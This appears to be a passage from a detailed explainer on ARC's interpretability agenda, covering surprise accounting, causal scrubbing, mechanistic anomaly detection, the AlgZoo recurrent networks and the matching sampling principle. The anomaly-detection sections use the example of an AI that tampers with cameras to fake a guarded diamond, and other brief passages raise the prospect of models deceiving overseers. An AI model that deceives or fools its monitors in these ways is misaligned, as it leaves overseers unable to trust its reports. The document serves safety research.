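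ARC concluded that layer-by-layer modelling was fundamentally flawed and that distributions over activations were too restrictive. It suggested tracking only summary quantities such as averages and covariances, even if no actual distribution has exactly those values. The information gain we calculated above compares two distributions, so it would no longer apply to such an explanation, and we would need a new way to calculate the first part of the score.

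### Searching over paths and swaps

We can also search over causal scrubbing hypotheses. In the simplest version, an explanation only has to specify which paths matter. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) defines a hypothesis as the claim that a chosen set of paths accounts for the relationship between input and output. Sets of paths allow finer distinctions than sets of components. For example, an attention head might matter because of its effect on one later head but not on another.

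A surprise score must also account for which of the other paths share a replacement input. There are 52 possibilities for four paths, 678,570 for ten, and about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ for twenty. Trying them all soon becomes impractical, so the search has to use choices that can be adjusted gradually.

Generalized causal scrubbing makes this possible by giving each swap a continuous weight, the probability that one input replaces another. If a node represents temperature, an input at 20.1 degrees can be a very likely replacement for one at 20.2, a less likely one for 21, and a very unlikely one for 30. The information gain for a path is log₂ |D| minus the entropy of its weights. If the dataset has 256 inputs and the weights have 5 bits of entropy, the gain is 8 − 5 = 3 bits.

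Free weights would let the search improve the network instead of explaining it. In the earlier example of a sum that is always 2 too high, the search could learn to replace the fourth element with −1 every time, which would cut the average error from 2 to 1. Ordinary causal scrubbing can't do this, because it draws every input as often as the dataset does. If the weights have to follow the same rule, the average error goes back to 2, and the search still can't determine whether the fourth element matters.

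An entropy budget limits the information gain, which directs the search toward specific explanations. For the network that checks for numbers greater than 3, a budget of 1 bit rules out the empty claim that the whole network gives the correct answer, so the search has to find the particular feature that each node passes on. Redwood Research similarly calls a hypothesis more specific when it samples more activations independently and so permits more swaps.

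Running the search with several budgets would avoid having to choose one in advance. In this example, performance should improve until the budget reaches 0.63 bits, which is enough for the correct hypothesis, and then stay the same. For a real network, performance might not level off at such a clear point.

Computation is a serious obstacle. Propagating averages and covariances through a ten-layer network takes ten steps, one per layer. Causal scrubbing with 1,000 inputs, 100 paths and ten resamples of each would take roughly ten million steps. Finding permitted swaps by trial and error can also be slow, because for a hypothesis with a gain of 20.6 bits, only about one random combination in 1.6 million is permitted.

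### From known behaviour to unknown behaviour

An explanation of what a network has done may also indicate what it would do on untested inputs. Suppose a network has run on a million samples without failing. We can look for the best explanation of the claim that it fails less than once in a million samples, then calculate the failure rate this explanation implies. That rate may be far too low to measure by testing.

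In an example from ARC, an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. If we find a feature in the network for each of these ways, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, then presuming the features are independent gives a failure rate of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

The second part of the score can hardly test this figure. An explanation that implies a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ leaves 0.14 bits of surprise about a million successes, and one that implies 10⁻⁴⁰ leaves almost none, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on how the explanation describes the network's structure. If a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs activates all 20 features, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁹. A million samples would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the search would have to find it in the weights or detect it as training introduces it.

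### Good outcomes for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input when the network gives a good result for an unusual reason. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault monitored by cameras. The cameras normally show a diamond because it is in the vault, but they would also show one if someone stole it and put a picture of it in front of the lens.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to start with an explanation π of the regular pattern, in this case that the diamond remains in the vault. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.) In terms of a heuristic estimator G, the method has two stages:

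1. On trusted data, find an explanation π for which G(average loss | π) is low.
2. On a new input, calculate G(loss on this input | π). If the actual loss is low but the estimate is high, flag the input.

In the network with the numbers, suppose that the second number never exceeds 3 in the trusted data, so only node A's check on the first number matters. The explanation keeps A and lets B's activation come from any other trusted input. Now the network receives (1, 7, 2) and correctly outputs TRUE because B detects the 7. The explanation predicts FALSE because B's replacement activation comes from an input with a small second number, so the method flags the input.

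The method detects unfamiliar mechanisms, so it will also flag harmless ones. An ARC researcher listed such false positives among the most worrying objections to the plan. The method can also miss harmful mechanisms if the explanation is incomplete, for instance if the explanation omits components that suppress others.

*MAD Agenda* describes a closely related idea called "downgrading", which discards parts of a network but keeps reasonable average performance. The simpler network should predict low loss on ordinary inputs, but not on inputs where the full network gets low loss for an anomalous reason. *MAD Agenda* suggests heuristic estimation and causal scrubbing as candidate methods for producing the simpler network.

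Most experiments use simpler detectors. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* recommends doing empirical work without waiting for a principled definition of a "reason". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests many detectors built on language models' internal features and finds that they work well on only some tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* warns that methods based on internal activations are vulnerable to obfuscation, and instead measures how far a small set of trusted examples can account for an output. None of this work tests a search guided by total surprise, so it doesn't show whether ARC's version would work.

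### How to divide limited explanatory capacity

Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because of doubts about the plan, and published them later that year. Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious version would work at about 0%, and reported that colleagues usually said 10–20%.

One doubt was about capacity allocation, which is how a search should divide its limited resources among everything it could explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A score that rewards short explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory. The model works without that theory, and the search could run out of computing power before it explained anything relevant to safety.

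An average score can also direct effort away from dangerous behaviour. ARC noted that a feature for "lethality" might help a lot in predicting the chance of catastrophe but very little in predicting typical activations. Including it would therefore do little to improve an activation model's average fit, which is what the model is trained for. In 2024, ARC considered how to find a better loss function one of the major open questions for this approach.

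ARC's first answer was to focus the search on catastrophes. A weaker but trusted model, given much more time to think, would judge whether an action was catastrophic. Researchers could treat this judge and the original network as one large network, then trace back from the judge's verdict to the parts of the original network that affect it. Matolcsi agreed that this might make allocation easier in theory but said ARC had no plan for tracing the signal back.

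One reader pointed out that ordinary training already divides a model's capacity sensibly without anyone specifying how. Matolcsi replied that training only has to find whatever improves performance. The search for explanations also has to account for deliberate deception, even when doing so doesn't help predict performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't help either.

By 2026, ARC no longer thought it needed to allocate capacity in this way. It now hopes for one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure training produced in it. The estimator would handle unimportant, unstructured details by computing for longer. This removes the need to choose what to explain, but the search has to find an explanation that covers much more. ARC acknowledged that the change makes the plan look more ambitious, but thought it also makes the plan easier to prove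 wrong.

### Facts about the world that the model only learned

Matolcsi worried most about empirical regularities, which are facts that a model learned from its data. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often occur together. No search through the weights can find the full reason, which lies in the history of the world, so the explanation has to include the fact as a given.

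But if an explanation may take facts as given, it could take too many. "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" also describes a pattern in the data, and accepting it would hide what ARC wants to find. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept. ARC had listed a related problem, that regularities such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess can also emerge in a system with precise rules.

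In its 2026 reply, ARC says it now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent. It takes facts as given only when they describe data from an unknown source.

Among those facts, ARC prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" accounts for a tiny part of a model's parameters, so it adds few bits in surprise accounting. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, because stating it requires specifying the model. It adds an enormous number of bits, so a search would look for an explanation of the good behaviour that adds fewer. This answer is reasonable if ARC can measure the complexity of such facts, but that depends on the choice of reference class, which is unsettled.

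Other facts come from tools and people. If a model solves problems by running code, an explanation of its success must include the fact that the code interpreter works. ARC intends to learn such facts by predicting intermediate quantities, such as the interpreter's results. If the model builds another AI to do the work, the explanation might rely on the new AI's goals and competence. Matolcsi warned that the description "it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits both an honest guard and one that tampers with the cameras. ARC replied that its plan never guaranteed the safety of AIs that a model builds.

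ARC hasn't tested its answer about regularities and has made it a lower priority than explaining networks in purely computational settings. An ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that every realistic application has to deal with the question, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

### Whether a search would find explanations at all

The plan also assumes that explanations exist and that a search can find them, and Matolcsi doubted both assumptions. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time, but no one has created a general formal language for them. ARC's researchers looked for simple arguments behind famous mathematical claims and usually found them, but they found none for the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any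 two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, so ARC had to assume that it was false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) argues for the second assumption. Once there is a formal test for explanations, finding one becomes a well-defined search. If a network has 175 billion parameters and an explanation needs no more than that, a random search would find the explanation at least as quickly as it would find the network. For a search that improves a network in small steps, the same has to hold at every step. If there is a good explanation before a step, updating it should take no larger a change than the one made to the network. ARC considers it plausible that this reasoning extends to gradient descent.

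ARC found a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. About 200 bits are enough to state the rules, but a correlation between distant cells might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation larger than the system it explains.

ARC answers that a pattern has to appear often to cause a noticeable correlation. A glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, fits in a 3 × 3 block, so about one random block in 512 matches a given glider. A search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does will soon find one. ARC therefore replaced its claim about size with the conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more effort than finding the model and running it.

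The argument suggests that a search could succeed but doesn't show that it would. Its strongest version is about random search, which nobody uses to train large networks. Gradient descent works on networks because each small improvement in the weights tends to lower the loss, but an explanation may not improve as gradually. Even in Hilton's circuit, small steps lower the total surprise only if two patterns improve together.

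If the conjecture is false, ARC suspects that the problem would affect more than its own plan. Telling whether a model protects people or only makes them look safe also requires an efficient way to distinguish the two mechanisms. Without one, even perfect labels for every situation wouldn't be enough to train a reliable detector. In 2022, ARC had neither a proof that such distinctions are always feasible nor a convincing counterexample. Even if the search for explanations failed for some networks, ARC expected a formal definition of explanation to give interpretability researchers a precise goal.

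*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the group's executive director, says that explanations very likely exist but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. The director puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that a failure may well become clear within 6 to 12 months. The director therefore agrees with Matolcsi that the main risk is in finding explanations, but disagrees about how large that risk is.

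### What ARC kept in 2026

The updated plan still begins by watching training. ARC wants to convert the network's structure, as it develops, into advice for an estimator that doesn't rely on sampled outputs. The estimator would then calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and developers would train the network to reduce that probability.

The main change is that ARC's best guess for how to describe the structure is now some form of compression, inspired partly by a measure called sophistication. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the actual network looks like a typical, random member. For Hilton's circuit, the set would contain every circuit with the two patterns, and the choices that the patterns leave free would look random. Like total surprise, sophistication separates structure from what remains once the structure is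 known. ARC also wants to limit how much computation the description needs. In principle, a short program and a random seed fully specify AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, but running the program means repeating all of its training.

ARC would now learn the distribution of inputs from real data but analyse the network itself without relying on that data. Its reason is that training has optimized the network's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature in this way.

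Mechanistic anomaly detection is optional in the new plan and mostly on hold. According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it.

ARC's ideas about finding structure and using it as advice are still half-formed. The post says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that good toy examples would be a major success, while continued failure would be a serious warning. Matolcsi had proposed a similar test in 2025, saying that a single method that explained several small networks with different tasks would be extremely impressive, but explaining just one would be much weaker evidence.

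## Networks of 10 to 432 parameters, scored

Matolcsi's proposed test requires small trained networks that nobody has explained yet. In 2026 ARC published a collection of them called AlgZoo, to which Matolcsi contributed. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

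Here an explanation is an estimate of a network's accuracy from its weights alone. It counts as a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimization.

### Networks that read one number at a time

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent neural networks, which read their input one number at a time and keep a hidden state, a short list of values that they update at each step. With n inputs x₀, x₁, …, the calculation is:

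- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W^hh hₜ + W^hi xₜ)
- scores = W^oh hₙ

Here h is the hidden state, each W is a table of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden neurons has d + d² + nd weights. ARC studied three of them, using inputs drawn independently from the standard bell curve:

| Hidden neurons | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
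|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full understanding |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full, but less clear |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

### Six regions of the plane

With two inputs, the second-largest number is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

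ARC began by rescaling the neurons. If we divide all the weights into a neuron by 4 and multiply all the weights out of it by 4, the network's outputs stay the same, because ReLU(4z) = 4 ReLU(z). Rescaling in this way turns the two input weights into +1 and −1. If we call the neurons u and v, their new values at each step are

- u = ReLU(x − au + bv)
- v = ReLU(−x + cu − dv)

where x is the current input and the u and v on the right are the old values. In the trained network, a and d are between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. At the end, Δ = −pu + qv, where p and q are positive.

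After the first input, only one neuron is active. It is u if x₀ is positive and v if x₀ is negative. The second input can then leave either neuron active, or both. This gives six regions, with a different formula for Δ in each:

| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above cx₀ | u | p(ax₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between ax₀ and cx₀ | Both | (pa + qc)x₀ − (p + q)x₁ |
| Positive | Below ax₀ | v | q(cx₀ − x₁) |
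| Negative | Above dx₀ | u | p(bx₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between bx₀ and dx₀ | Both | (pb + qd)x₀ − (p + q)x₁ |
| Negative | Below bx₀ | v | q(dx₀ − x₁) |

Where only one neuron is active, the network is always right. In the first row, for example, x₁ is greater than cx₀ and therefore greater than both x₀ and ax₀, so Δ is negative, as it should be.

The line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, runs through the two regions with both neurons active. The network is always right in these regions only if x₀ and x₁ have equal multipliers. For example, if p = q = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, both multipliers in the second row are 2, so Δ = 2(x₀ − x₁). ARC found that in each region of the trained network, the two multipliers agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

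We can calculate the error rate from this difference. The point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle between the network's boundary and the line x₀ = x₁. A difference of 1 part in 2¹¹ tilts the boundary by about 1/2¹² radians. This gap appears once for positive numbers and once for negative numbers, for a total of 1/2¹¹ radians out of 2π. The predicted error rate is therefore 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

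The analysis also led ARC to hand-build a network that is always right. In this network, a, b, c and d are all 1, so the final values of u and v are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). On the inputs 3 and 5, u is 2 and v is 0, and the network correctly chooses the first position.

### Counting the 40 bits

ARC then added up the surprise in each step of the explanation:

| Step | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
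| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Check whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Work out the six regions | 0 |
| Check which multiplier is larger in the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| Check that the multipliers nearly match in the other two regions | 22 |
| Surprise given the explanation | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

Under ARC's rules, rescaling and working out the regions add no bits. Each near-match adds 11 bits because two unrelated multipliers would agree this closely only about once in 2¹¹ cases.

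Four of the 40 bits appear to be unnecessary. In a region with one active neuron, which multiplier is larger depends only on whether a, b, c or d is above 1. In the first row of the table of regions, for instance, the multipliers are pa and p. The 40 bits already cover whether each of a, b, c and d is above 1, so by ARC's own rule the four comparisons should add nothing, and the total falls to 36.

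Two smaller savings bring the total to about 33 bits, two-thirds of which come from the near-matches. The first saves 1 bit: the names of the neurons are arbitrary, so either input weight can be the positive one as long as the other is negative. The second is that the explanation uses only p and q, each a difference between two output weights, so it needs two signs there instead of four.

### Why the match with optimization is a judgement

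ARC considers it plausible that about 40 bits of optimization went into selecting this network, because training probably had to make the multipliers almost equal. This is reasonable, since the two near-matches would happen by chance in only about one in 4 million networks. If more training had brought the multipliers to within 1 part in 2¹⁵, the surprise of the explanation would have risen by 8 bits, and the bits of optimization presumably by about as much.

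Nobody has measured the optimization. One way would be to draw networks at random and see how many are this accurate, but if only one in 2⁴⁰ is, finding one would take about a trillion draws. The number of bits in the weights gives a loose upper limit, which is 320 bits if each of the 10 weights takes 32 bits to store.

The true figure could also be well below 40 bits. If the alternatives to this network were all the rules that divide the plane along two random rays from the origin, about one in 80 million would make as few errors as the network, which corresponds to 26 bits. A different set of signs might also produce an accurate network, so training may not have had to select this one. Hilton's circuit had a similar gap, between 23 bits and 4.3.

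The surprise of the explanation also depends on the reference class. Each near-match adds 11 bits if the ratio of the two multipliers could have been anything from 0 to 2, and 12 bits if it could have been anything from 0 to 4. Surprise and optimization therefore match only roughly, but the explanation's total surprise is small enough that any large hidden coincidence seems unlikely.

### Why checking every region fails in deeper networks

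ARC describes this analysis as fairly brute-force, because it checks the regions one by one. That works for six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which for a recurrent network is the number of inputs it reads.

We can work out an upper limit on the number of regions. The sign of the first input gives two regions. At the second input, each of the d neurons can add one dividing line within each region, splitting it into up to d + 1 pieces. With two neurons and two inputs, the limit is 2 × 3 = 6, the number in the table. It is 2 × 5 × 11 = 110 with four neurons and three inputs, and about 4 × 10³¹ with 16 neurons and ten inputs.

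Many of these regions may never occur, but even a tiny fraction of them would be too many. At 32 bits per weight, the 432-parameter network's weights contain 13,824 bits, which is the most optimization training can have applied. If checking each region added 1 bit, an explanation with more than 13,824 regions would have more surprise than optimization could account for. Listing all the weights would take fewer bits but explain nothing. The growth in the number of regions also makes the calculation slower than running the network on a sample of inputs.

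### Approximate symmetries in the 32-parameter network

The network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input. ARC considered it already too deep for a purely brute-force explanation to be adequate. Comparing three scores in each of up to 110 regions could add hundreds of bits.

ARC instead used approximate symmetries, which let it apply the result for one region to others. ARC reports that George Robinson described these symmetries in the notes *Symmetric RNNs*, and that Hilton used them in the notes *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models*.

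The smaller network that ARC built by hand has a simple symmetry. If we reverse the signs of both inputs and swap the two neurons, Δ changes only its sign. The network's behavior for positive x₀ therefore determines its behavior for negative x₀, so we can skip half the regions.

Noticing a symmetry also adds surprise, however. In the trained 10-parameter network, the symmetry would require a to equal d, b to equal c, and p to equal q. Establishing these three equalities to within 1 part in 2¹¹ would add about 33 bits and save only the 11 bits for the second near-match. In a network with more regions, a single symmetry can replace many more checks, so it is more likely to lower the total. A looser symmetry adds fewer bits but makes the estimate less accurate.

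Hilton's notes give two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, and Hilton scored both for surprise. The estimates rely on different approximate symmetries, so they use different amounts of computation. ARC concluded that it more or less fully understands this network, but it is less sure of this than for the smaller network. The estimates were roughly as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

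The approximations matter more here because the network is wrong on 1.5% of inputs, about 200 times as often as the 10-parameter network, and a full explanation has to predict that error rate. ARC again used what it had learned to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### Running maximums in the 432-parameter network

Neither brute force nor symmetries were enough to explain the network with 16 neurons and ten inputs, so ARC looked for features, which are quantities the neurons compute that have a recognisable meaning.

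After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to depend almost entirely on each other and the input. Their weights are close to whole numbers, which gives these approximate rules for each new input x:

- neuron 2 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4)
- neuron 4 = ReLU(x − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or 0 if every number so far has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it. If the network reads 0.5, −0.3, 1.2 and 0.8, the values are:

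| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum always equals the running maximum because ReLU(x − m) = max(x, m) − m. If m is the old maximum, adding neuron 4's output to it gives max(x, m), the new maximum.

Neurons 6 and 7 use these values:

- neuron 6 = ReLU(old neuron 2 − x)
- neuron 7 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 − x)

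By the same identity, neuron 7 holds the maximum of all the inputs so far, minus the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, except that its maximum excludes the second-latest input, because the old neuron 2 doesn't include it yet. After the four inputs above, neuron 7 is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Neuron 6 excludes the 1.2, so its maximum is 0.8 and its value is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

Neuron 1 adds the old values of neurons 2, 4 and 6, then subtracts the old value of neuron 7 and the new input. The running maximum cancels out, leaving a maximum that excludes the third-latest input, again minus the latest input.

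ARC calls these "leave-one-out-maximum" features. They are useful for this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest. In the example, leaving out 1.2 gives 0.8, the second-largest number, while leaving out any other number still gives 1.2. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. It has 22 hidden neurons and so 726 weights, while the trained network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights.

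### Why these features don't give an estimate

ARC still doesn't consider the trained network explained. The analysis covers 5 of its 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections that are harder to separate. The hand-built network shows one way to solve the task, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons with neurons in the hand-built one. The trained network has six fewer neurons, so it can't be an exact copy.

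The features are also approximate, because the weights are close to whole numbers but not equal to them. The resulting errors matter more for neurons that depend on the values of several others, such as neuron 1. To estimate accuracy, we would have to work out how often these errors change which position gets the highest score, and we can't do that from a list of features.

Without any analysis, a crude estimate of the network's accuracy is 10%, since there are ten positions to choose from. Someone who recognises the leave-one-out maximums might assume that the network uses them perfectly and guess 100%. This is much closer to the true 95.3%, but it is no better than an estimate from testing the network on about 20 random inputs, and it explains none of the mistakes. Recognising features can therefore improve our idea of how a network works without giving us an explanation we can score.

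ARC expects that a good estimate will have to combine features with the symmetries and region checks that worked on the smaller networks, and that most of the work will have to be automated. It has set the challenge of finding an estimate as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, which it would consider a major breakthrough. A full understanding, measured in bits, would be even harder to reach.

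### Attempts by readers

Several people took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One reader accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden state. The reader used a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern and had not examined the rest of the network.

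Martin Keane found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when all inputs except the two largest were 0. This suggests its mistakes come from interference by the other eight inputs. Almost every ablation severely reduced accuracy, so the 11 neurons ARC hadn't explained can't simply be unimportant.

Keane also proposed an account of how the network stores positions. Its hidden state moves along a spiral as it processes the list, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes lists where the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists where it comes after. Without it, the network's output could mix up the two positions.

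Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activations. Keane replied in ARC's comment thread that the calculation can be simplified because the same neurons tend to stay active after a large input. While they do, the remaining steps amount to multiplying by one fixed table of numbers. There are 90 such tables, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

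The simplification makes the network easier to analyse, but Keane was unsure whether it was what the commenter had asked for. It works best when only two inputs matter, and the network makes no mistakes in those cases. To estimate the 4.7% error rate, we would also have to include the other eight inputs and predict when they change which neurons are active. For a surprise score, we would also need to count the coincidences behind all 90 patterns of active neurons.

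There seems to be no published solution to the challenge. In June 2026 ARC wrote that good estimation methods based on the weights of trained networks were hard to design even for tiny models. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling as an intermediate target that can be surprisingly difficult to reach. Both statements predate the long run of AI proofs that began in September, so they are weak evidence of what current AI systems could do with the problem. The problem would suit these systems well because a program can check an estimate's accuracy.

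### Other trained networks

The 10-parameter network appears to be the only trained network with a published step-by-step account in bits. ARC cites earlier attempts to fully understand networks that check parentheses or do modular addition, but says that the field is still far from fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's own definition. Researchers scored the parenthesis checker only by loss recovered.

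Wu's estimate for the max-of-k network is the closest other candidate, but it has no total in bits. It would be harder to score than the 10-parameter explanation, whose steps are mostly checks with two possible results. To combine two ten-bin distributions, the method in ARC (2024) calculates a result for each of the 100 pairs of bins, sorts the results, and averages them in groups of ten. It does this repeatedly, and each result is a number that depends on the network's weights. To count the surprise, we would have to decide how unusual each number is and which numbers follow from others.

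## Error against computing cost as a second score

Counting bits has given the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a clear full explanation of only one trained network, the one with 10 parameters. Since 2025, ARC has mostly used a second score, the mean squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation. It tries to beat random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs. ARC considers this goal more concrete than its earlier ones and closer to useful applications.

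### The error of random sampling

Suppose a network's output has average μ and variance σ² over random inputs. If we add up the outputs for N independent inputs, the sum has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N gives the sample average and divides the variance by N², so

mean squared error = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N.

For example, the 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number is right 95.3% of the time, so σ² = 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. With 1,000 inputs the mean squared error is 0.000045, so the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. Reducing the typical error tenfold takes 100 times as many inputs.

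The formula holds however complicated the network is, which makes sampling hard to beat. We can also use it to express any estimate's accuracy as a number of samples. An estimate with a mean squared error of σ²/5,000 is as accurate as 5,000 samples, and it beats sampling if it takes less computation than 5,000 runs of the network.

### Noise in the weights

Mean squared error is an average, but a single trained network has only one true accuracy to compare estimates with. An estimator that always returned 0.953 would have no error on the 432-parameter network, and a poor method might produce the right figure by luck.

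One remedy is to add random noise to the weights. This turns one network into a family of similar networks with different accuracies, and the estimator has to estimate each copy's accuracy from its weights. A constant guess no longer works, and a method is unlikely to get every copy right by luck.

Wu's test of the max-of-k estimate on 100 noisy copies of the network shows how much this can matter. On the original network, the estimate was off by 0.00002. Sampling would need up to 250,000 inputs to match that, since the variance was at most 0.0001. On the noisy copies, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, so their mean squared error was at least 0.025² = 0.000625. Sampling can match that with 400 inputs or fewer, because the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25.

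The experimenter chooses how much noise to add. With very little noise, all the copies have almost the same accuracy, so a constant guess still does well. Too much noise destroys the structure that training produced, and the test then provides little evidence about the original network.

### How the two scores differ

Surprise accounting gives a criterion for when an explanation is complete, which is that its total surprise is as low as the bits of optimization. But both numbers depend on a reference class, and nobody has settled how to choose one. Measuring error against compute avoids this problem, because a program only has to count operations and compare the estimate with a very large sample. The score also measures whether a method gives an accurate answer with a reasonable amount of compute, which is what applications need.

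However, this score has no stopping point. If an estimate is as accurate as one from 5,000 samples, a better understanding of the network might make it as accurate as one from a million, and we can't tell from the score whether such an understanding exists.

The score also doesn't distinguish an explanation from an efficient way of sampling. ARC therefore also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't formally defined. Its working rule, in its 2026 account, is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the network, its parts, and anything calculated from them. An estimator may choose at random which parts to examine, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest.

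### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right advice. Here each input to the network has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator receives c and has to estimate the average output over random x. For every architecture M, the principle says, there is an estimator G. For every setting θ of the weights, there is a piece of advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

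- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the performance of sampling with N = 1/ε² inputs.

An earlier version of the principle had no contexts, so the advice could state the answer. If the context c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, too many to list, so the advice has to describe the network in a way that helps with most of them. ARC asks for accuracy only on average because a context could contain a complicated program, and the advice can't describe a program that someone chooses later.

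The principle is a claim that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it. In a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that takes about as long and produces the advice. Training and explaining together would then take at most about twice as long as training alone. Neither version requires the estimator to check that the advice is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the second version already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness in training.

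### Why ARC believes it

ARC's main argument is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and mean propagation predicts that it outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true share is 49%. Sampling about 10,000 inputs is enough to detect the difference. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a difference this large can't be an accident, so some structure must cause it.

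One possibility is that several gates reuse the same inputs, which makes them correlated. Given advice about this, the estimator can correct for the correlation without running the circuit. Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given advice that only these bits matter, the estimator checks the combinations one by one.

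With time for only 512 checks, the estimator treats the remaining combinations as coin tosses. Its mean squared error is then 512 × 0.25/1,024² ≈ 0.00012, compared with 0.25/512 ≈ 0.00049 for sampling with 512 inputs. This factor of four is the estimator's smallest possible advantage in this example. With only 10 checks, its error is about a hundredth of sampling's. ARC aims only to match sampling because unstructured details like these 1,024 values limit the possible improvement for some amounts of computation. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

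If the principle is true, someone with the right advice could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. *Returning to ARC* goes further and conjectures that, as the computing budget grows, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. To show how far away this is, it notes that we can easily measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

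The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems that need no advice. In the first problem ARC solved, k random directions each divide space in half, and the task is to estimate how often a random point lies on the chosen side of all k divisions. That frequency is also the probability that a random one-layer network outputs only zeros. ARC's algorithm processes one direction at a time and keeps the best simple polynomial approximation to the answer so far. ARC has since extended the approach to other averages of random products, such as the chance that a random logic formula is true.

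### Cumulant propagation through a random network

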